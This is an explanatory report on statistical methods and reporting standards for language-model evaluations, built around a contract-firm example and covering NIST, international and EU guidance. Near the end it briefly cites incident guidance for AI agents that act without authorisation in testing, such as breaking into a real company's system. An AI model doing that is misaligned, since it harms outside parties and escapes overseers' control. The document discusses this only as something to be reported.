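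*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.23 and multiplies the number of items needed by 2.1. Testers should therefore decide beforehand which comparisons they care about. The contract firm registered a single comparison between two models, so it needs no correction. If it also looks for differences by supplier, contract length and language, it should either correct for all of those comparisons or present the results as ideas for another test.

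### HiBayES for nested and scarce data

Evaluation results often have several levels. Trials belong to items, items to a benchmark, and benchmarks to a field such as coding. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute extended the mixed model to all these levels. Their Bayesian method combines the results with a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before the test. They designed it partly for tests of agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluation may have fewer than 20 results.

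Its main advantage is partial pooling, where each group's estimate also uses the other groups' results. Suppose the firm's model averages 85% across most types of contract but gets only one of four leases right. Four leases are weak evidence, so the estimate for leases should be between 25% and 85%. If accuracy typically differs by 10 points between types, a simple version of the calculation gives about 71%. If the model had got 25 of 100 leases right, the same calculation would give about 32%, because the leases would then provide most of the evidence.

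In the paper's first worked example, which has plenty of data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items right. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning items. HiBayES put overall performance halfway between the two fields, at about 66%. This is more sensible if both fields matter equally, but averaging the two scores gives the same number. The right weights depend on what the tester means by "overall", which no statistical method can determine.

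The third example is closer to the intended use. Four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, the test of web browsing and work with files, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. A standard regression predicts more results in between, so Luettgau and colleagues used a version in which each task's chance of success could be close to 0 or 1, and it fitted the data better. They also concluded that more reasoning improves performance, partly because this version fitted better than one that ignored reasoning effort. But those two versions also differed in another way, so the direct estimates of the effect of reasoning are better evidence. They showed a benefit for o3-mini at every level of difficulty and for o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

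Priors need care because they can distort scores when there are few items. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior makes a standard deviation of more than 0.2 log-odds between fields unlikely. That is the difference between 50% and 55%, but the two fields turned out to be 1.8 apart. The thousands of items in the example outweighed the prior, but with 15 items per field, it would have pulled the two scores much too close together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before using it, which would reveal this problem.

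Calling two models equivalent whenever one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's is risky, because this happens easily when one model has very little data. If one model scores 80% on 5,000 items and another gets seven of ten right, the first interval is about 79% to 81% and the second about 40% to 89%. The rule would call them equivalent, although the second model could be 30 points worse. It is safer to state the largest difference that wouldn't matter, such as 2 points, and check whether the whole interval for the difference lies between -2 and +2 points.

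### Simple formulas or regression

Miller recommends the simple formulas, with corrections for pairs and shared sources. These formulas require no assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and they work for any numerical score as long as there are many independent items or sources. A reader can check most of them with a calculator. For a test with thousands of questions, the extra precision of a regression may not justify the assumptions it requires.

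In their talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, the statistical software developers Kuhn and Couch (2025) call this approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". They argue for regression because existing methods already handle nearly everything an evaluation can produce, including graded answers, several models, repeated runs and different human raters. In their example, three models each answered 25 programming questions three times, and graders marked each answer as incorrect, partly correct or correct. A regression can use all three grades without assuming that "partly correct" is worth exactly half. It also lets researchers state directly how likely one model is to be the better one. For Claude 4 Sonnet against GPT 4.1, Kuhn and Couch put this probability at 92.3%.

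The example also shows how regressions can go wrong. The talk labels 0.92 to 3.26 as a 95% interval for the ratio of the two models' odds of a better grade, but the reported p-value of 0.156 implies that it is a 90% interval. A 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.7. The regression also leaves out the term g, so it assumes that Claude's advantage is the same on every question. If Claude always solves certain questions that GPT always fails, the regression counts the three runs of each question as three pieces of evidence when they are closer to one, which makes the 92.3% too high.

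Mandujano Reyes shows that when two models are tested on the same independent items, Miller's paired test and the corresponding regression give exactly the same result. When groups of items share a source, the two methods still agree if items are equally correlated within every source. A clear disagreement therefore suggests that items are more strongly correlated within some sources than within others.

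Regression can also lose precision if the tester leaves out a term. In the comparison of six models, Mandujano Reyes first included a random effect for the subject but not for the question, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for the question lowered it to 0.0130, almost the same as the 0.0128 from Miller's simple formula. In a separate simulation with weakly related items, the regression program returned an estimate of zero clustering.

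For one score or one planned comparison, as in the firm's case, the simple formulas are the better default, with a Wilson or Bonett–Price interval if the test is small. Regression is worth the work when there are many models or several levels of data, or when the tester wants to know which items are hard. Anyone who uses it can make several checks:

- Calculate the simple estimate too, and explain any large difference.
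- Simulate results from the fitted regression and compare them with the real ones. On GAIA, a standard regression would produce too few tasks with ten passes or ten failures.
- Repeat a Bayesian analysis with a different prior. If the conclusion changes, the data are too scarce to support it.
- Run the estimation from several starting points and confirm that it reaches the same answer.

### Sorting the failures

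None of these methods can establish whether a score measures the right property. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, puts that question before all the statistical ones. Error analysis, which means reading the failures and sorting them by cause, can help answer it.

Suppose the firm's current model gets 279 of the 310 contracts right and the vendor's model gets 295. Only the vendor's is right on 23 contracts and only the current one on seven. The lead is 5.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 8.6, and it meets the firm's criterion of 5 points for switching. Before signing anything, the firm sorts the failures:

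| Cause of the failure | Current model | Vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Right date in a form that the scoring program rejected | 14 | 1 |
| Wrong effective date | 8 | 6 |
| Right clause and effective date, but a mistake in adding the term | 5 | 4 |
| Mistake by the paralegal | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 15 |

The firm wanted to know which model finds the right date, but formatting accounts for 13 of the 16 contracts separating the two models' scores. If the scoring program accepted every unambiguous date format, the current model would score 94.5% and the vendor's 95.5%. The firm can fix the formatting with a few lines of code and keep its present supplier.

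As with human grading, a second person should sort the failures independently, and neither person should know which model gave each answer. Each cause's share of the failures is a rough estimate because the failures are so few. Formatting caused 14 of the current model's 31 failures, or 45%, but the interval for that share runs from 29% to 62%. The firm should also read some of the answers marked as correct, since a model may have given the right date for the wrong reason, for example by taking the renewal date from a contract that renews on the day its initial term ends.

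## Reporting results and the official guidance

In the contract firm's planned comparison, the vendor's model scored 95.2% and the current model 90.0%. A purchasing manager who sees only these two figures will probably switch, because they don't show that most of the gap came from date formats. The firm's report has to include enough detail for a reader to find such problems.

### Checking a result and repeating it

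To check the result, a reader needs a file with both models' answers for every contract. The file should include the dates themselves, because a list of right and wrong marks wouldn't reveal the 15 correct dates that the scoring program rejected.

To repeat the test, someone needs the contracts, the exact prompts, the settings and the same version of each model. Outsiders can't repeat it because the contracts are confidential. In a year or two the firm may not be able to either, if a provider has withdrawn one of the models. Another company could run a similar test on its own contracts if the firm explains how it drew its sample, worded its prompts and scored the dates. But a similar test can't confirm the firm's numbers, because any difference in results could be due to the different contracts.

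### TEL'M's reporting form

Cybenko and colleagues end TEL'M with a draft form for reporting tests of language models. It has 24 fields in six parts. The firm might fill it in like this for the vendor's model:

| Part | Field | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Name | The vendor's model |
| | Version | Exact version and dates of the test |
| | Training details | Unpublished |
| | Benchmarks in training data | Unpublished |
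| | Fine-tuning | None by the firm |
| | Adaptations | One fixed prompt |
| Task tested | Description | Return the date on which a contract's initial term ends, or "none" |
| | Dependencies | The paralegal's dates |
| Property tested | Description | Accuracy |
| | Number of samples | 310 contracts, one trial each |
| | Distribution of samples | Random draw from the archive, without the contracts used for tuning |
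| | Testing algorithm | Exact match with the paralegal's date |
| Property metric | Description | Share of contracts with a match |
| | Type | Simple |
| | Distance distribution | Every contract counts equally |
| Test infrastructure | Name and location | The vendor's servers, reached from the firm's office |
| | Description | Ordinary laptop |
| | Time used | Two hours |
| | Post-processing | A script that compares dates |
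| Reproducibility | Benchmarks used | None |
| | Stochasticity and temperature | Temperature 0, but answers can still vary |
| | Open-source model | No |
| | Open training data | No |
| | Open test data | No, the contracts are confidential |

"Dependencies" means whatever the tester relies on to find the right answers. For the parity experiment, this was a line of Python.

The strangest omission is that the form has no field for the result, whether a score or a confidence interval, although missing error bounds are one of the eight inadequacies that Cybenko and colleagues criticise. Their completed form for the parity experiment leaves out the distances to monotonicity and the 99.9% confidence level. It also doesn't record that they trained four models, or which model they used for which test. Elsewhere in TEL'M they advise testers to record whether the model remembers earlier prompts and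 whether its developer is still training it, but the form has no field for either.

The form dates from April 2024, when few models had a separate reasoning mode and few testers gave them tools. The firm would need to add at least these fields:

| Extra field | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Switch if the vendor's model is 5 points better |
| Full prompt | The complete text for each model, including any system prompt |
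| Reasoning effort and length limits | Medium effort for both; no answer reached the limit |
| Tools and access | No tools, internet or shared folders |
| Tuning history | Five prompts per model, with all ten scores on the tuning contracts |
| Grader | Exact match; it rejected 14 right dates from the current model and 1 from the vendor's |
| Quality of the answer key | The paralegal made some mistakes on contracts that the models "failed"; nobody re-checked the others |
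| Result | The vendor's model leads by 5.2 points (95% interval 1.7 to 8.6) |
| Departures from the plan | After the run, the firm also accepted other date formats, and the lead fell to 1.0 point (−1.5 to +3.4) |

The last interval assumes that none of the eight contracts that both models failed was a formatting failure. The firm should report both results, because it chose the exact-match rule before seeing the data and the more generous rule afterwards. If it reported only the second result, a reader couldn't tell whether it had looked for a scoring rule that favoured its current supplier.

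The tuning history shows whether both models were tuned with comparable effort. A vendor that tried 100 prompts for its own model and one for a rival's could fill in the original form truthfully without revealing the difference. If the grader is a language model, the report also needs the grader's version, its prompt, and how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers.

### The official guidance

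Governments have begun to publish advice on evaluation. The main documents are two NIST drafts, AI 800-2 and AI 200-2 (*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026); the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science; and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Document | Issued by | Whom it binds | What it covers | What it leaves out |
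|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | CAISI, the AI centre at NIST | Nobody | Choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests | Other kinds of test |
| Guidance on automated evaluation (July 2026) | International Network | Nobody | Much the same, for outside evaluators, with more on elicitation | Building tests and interpreting results |
| AI 200-2 (draft, August 2026) | NIST | Nobody | Assessments built around an organisation's own objectives | A common test that would make organisations' results comparable |
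| EU code, chapter on safety and security | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign it | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Tests by buyers and other users |

#### NIST AI 800-2

NIST wrote AI 800-2 for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI. The draft reflects CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations. It groups numbered practices into three stages. The practices in the last stage cover statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and making qualified claims. NIST suggests publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an "emerging" practice.

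A qualified claim includes the conditions and limits of the result. "The vendor's model is 5 points more accurate" is unqualified. A qualified version is "The vendor's model matched the paralegal's dates 5.2 points more often on 310 contracts from the firm's archive, but most of this lead came from date formats." A manager who reads the qualified version is much less likely to make the wrong decision.

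NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. The International Network still cited the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

#### The comments on NIST's draft

Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside capability. They pointed out that NIST's risk management framework already makes "valid and reliable" the foundation of trustworthy AI. Under the draft, testers choose the number of trials per item by weighing cost against uncertainty. The researchers want NIST to require several trials per item, and they want reports to show how much the results vary on each task.

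That rule is sensible for agents that act without supervision, because the user needs to know whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again. It would not suit every test, since a tester who only wants an average score for a population usually learns more from new items than from repeats. The Princeton University researchers make a similar distinction when they discuss qualified claims, saying that 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks the work but too low when nobody does.

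Their argument for releasing transcripts is stronger. They had a language model compare full transcripts from the airline customer-service test with a list of rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Final scores would not have shown this.

NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is useful because it describes an attempt to apply the draft. NFHA is the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, and 17 other groups signed the letter. NFHA tested whether several language models steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when testers choose what to measure, because even a well-run evaluation can miss the worst harms if nobody looks for them.

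NFHA also found that automated scoring had missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates, which people discovered by reading the raw data. A provider may also withdraw the model that does the grading, and then the tester can no longer run the same evaluation. The letter gives no figures from the housing test, so readers can't judge how common these problems were.

The groups want evaluations in housing, lending, employment and similar areas to cover two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a model answers the same request differently depending on, for example, the buyer's race. Disparate impact means outcomes are worse for one group even if the model applies the same rule to every request. The groups also want results for each protected group, monitoring after a system is in use, and advice on what to do when a test reveals harm.

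Reporting results separately for each group takes more data. If a model is right on 90% of 1,000 requests, the margin of error is about 1.9 points. If those requests are split into five equal groups, the margin for each group is about 4.2 points, so a moderate difference between two groups could easily be due to chance. Disparate treatment is easier to test, because the tester can send the same request several times and change only the buyer's race.

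In several proposals, the groups say NIST should "require" something, which it can't do in a voluntary document. A government department could make the practices compulsory for companies that want to sell to it, but that would be a separate decision. NIST said at the start that it did not plan to publish the comments, and it does not appear to have answered them publicly.

#### The international guidance

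The International Network was founded in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its guidance builds on AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators, including new ones, who run tests that others have built.

The International Network recommends that reports state the purpose of the evaluation and give a measure of uncertainty. It also recommends version numbers for the test, so readers can tell whether two scores come from the same version. Evaluators should record the settings they discarded as well as those they kept, and say whether they switched off a model's safeguards or tried to get around them.

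The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is a serious gap because evaluators who follow all of its advice can still draw the wrong conclusion. It also leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people, though it refers readers to other work on some of these.

#### An organisation's own objectives

The NIST framework in AI 200-2 begins with what an organisation wants from a system. The organisation designs a "TEVV-Athlon" in four stages. This is a set of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) events that together produce data on the things the organisation cares about. For the contract firm, one event might be the test on 310 contracts, and another might be a month in which staff use the reminders and count missed renewals.

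This suits the firm better than a public benchmark. But two companies that design their own events will probably measure different things, so a buyer couldn't use their results to rank two models. The framework is also meant to cover every kind of AI system, not just language models. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026.

#### The European code

The EU code has more legal weight than the other documents. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The International Network notes that the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

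A result has internal validity if it is correct for the test as the evaluator ran it. The 5.2-point lead in the firm's test has weak internal validity because of the date formats. A result has external validity if it also holds in real use, and it is reproducible if other people can rerun the test and get much the same answer.

A test can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The public expiry-clause test is easy to repeat and may well be scored correctly, but it gives little evidence of how a model would handle whole contracts. Reproducibility can also conflict with external validity, because the public items that are easiest to rerun are also the most likely to be in the training data.

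#### The newest American drafts

On 24 November 2026 NIST opened comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model compared with, for example, an internet search, and it is one of the subjects that the international guidance leaves out. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

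CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It appears under this name in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for when an AI agent does something unauthorised during training or testing. The three on reporting are to contact the people affected, notify the government and inform the public. Under this guidance, an evaluator whose agent breaks into a real company's system during a test would report the break-in as well as the test score.

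### Evaluation Cards

All this guidance depends on evaluators writing more down. Reuel and colleagues tried another approach with Evaluation Cards, published in June 2026. They built software that collects information that is already public, puts it into a standard form and shows readers what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. (The abstract gives 101,843 results and the main text 101,955.)

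The form draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers about evaluation, and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Each score comes with a path that shows exactly what it measures. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of a benchmark called MATH-500, within a collection from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Without the path, a reader might compare it with a score on a different set of problems also called MATH.

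The software also flags missing settings, thin documentation, results that come only from the developer, and scores that differ between sources. It doesn't give grades. Policymakers can read a plain-language summary, and researchers can see the individual settings.

The public record turned out to have large gaps:

| What Reuel and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Results without a stated limit on answer length | 95.6% |
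| Results without a stated temperature | 93.9% |
| Results for agents without a stated plan or limits | 100% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differ by more than 5% | 94 of 181 |

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outsider had published results. On average, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' included none.

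These figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than what the evaluators published. Much of the data comes from public leaderboards and testing software that can export its settings. A developer may give the temperature in a long technical report that never reached the database, which could explain part of the difference between developers and outsiders. Still, a setting that takes a search through several documents to find isn't much help to someone comparing hundreds of results.

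The figure for benchmark documentation is harder to interpret. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in a list of 28 fields, the equivalent of three fields. But the software takes most benchmark descriptions from a separate collection of cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore almost certainly lacks a card, and its creators may have documented it well elsewhere. One field that was always empty, on whether a benchmark is still in use, was voluntary and so new that people had had little chance to fill it in.

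The disagreements between organisations are more worrying. Some differences above the 5% threshold will be due to chance, especially on small benchmarks. If a model has 70% accuracy on 100 items and the variance within items is 0.06, two runs on the same items would differ by more than 5 points about 15% of the time. With 1,000 items, this would almost never happen. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why 52% of the groups disagree, and differences in prompts, settings or scoring probably account for many of the disagreements. But the 181 groups may not be typical, because people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result.

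### Whether forms improve evaluations

Nobody seems to have compared evaluations that used a reporting form with similar ones that didn't. The evidence on compliance with such forms is discouraging. Few benchmark papers include uncertainty estimates, although the checklists of two major conferences have an item on them. Reuel and colleagues say that AI documentation forms and checklists have historically had low uptake, take a lot of effort, and make teams write the same information several times.

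A complete form can also describe a bad evaluation. The contract firm could truthfully write "exact match" under "testing algorithm" without noticing that the program rejects correct dates. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score doesn't measure rigour. If customers or regulators rewarded high scores, companies could raise theirs by filling in the easiest fields.

There is better evidence that publishing details helps other people find mistakes. Published details let readers catch the faulty consistency formula in the Princeton reliability study, let Kirgis and colleagues find the faults in the airline tasks, and let a reader of TEL'M's appendix see that the linear program in the main text is wrong. In each case, somebody checked a formula, a record or a worked example. A form would have helped only by prompting people to publish that material.

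Software can fill in some fields with little effort, including the model version, temperature, reasoning effort and length limits. People have to supply the purpose, the population and the reasons for the scoring rule, and mistakes in these fields are the most likely to change the decision. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. A small team like the firm's could reasonably let software record the settings and spend its time on the scoring rule and the answer key.

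Forms are probably most useful before the test. Preregistration, as the International Network describes it, includes reviewing a draft report before the evaluator starts setting up the model. The contract firm could have written its report in advance, with blanks for the numbers. To fill in the field on the scoring program's mistakes, it would have had to try the program on some spare contracts, and it would probably have seen the program mark correct dates wrong. It could then have fixed the program before running the 310 contracts.
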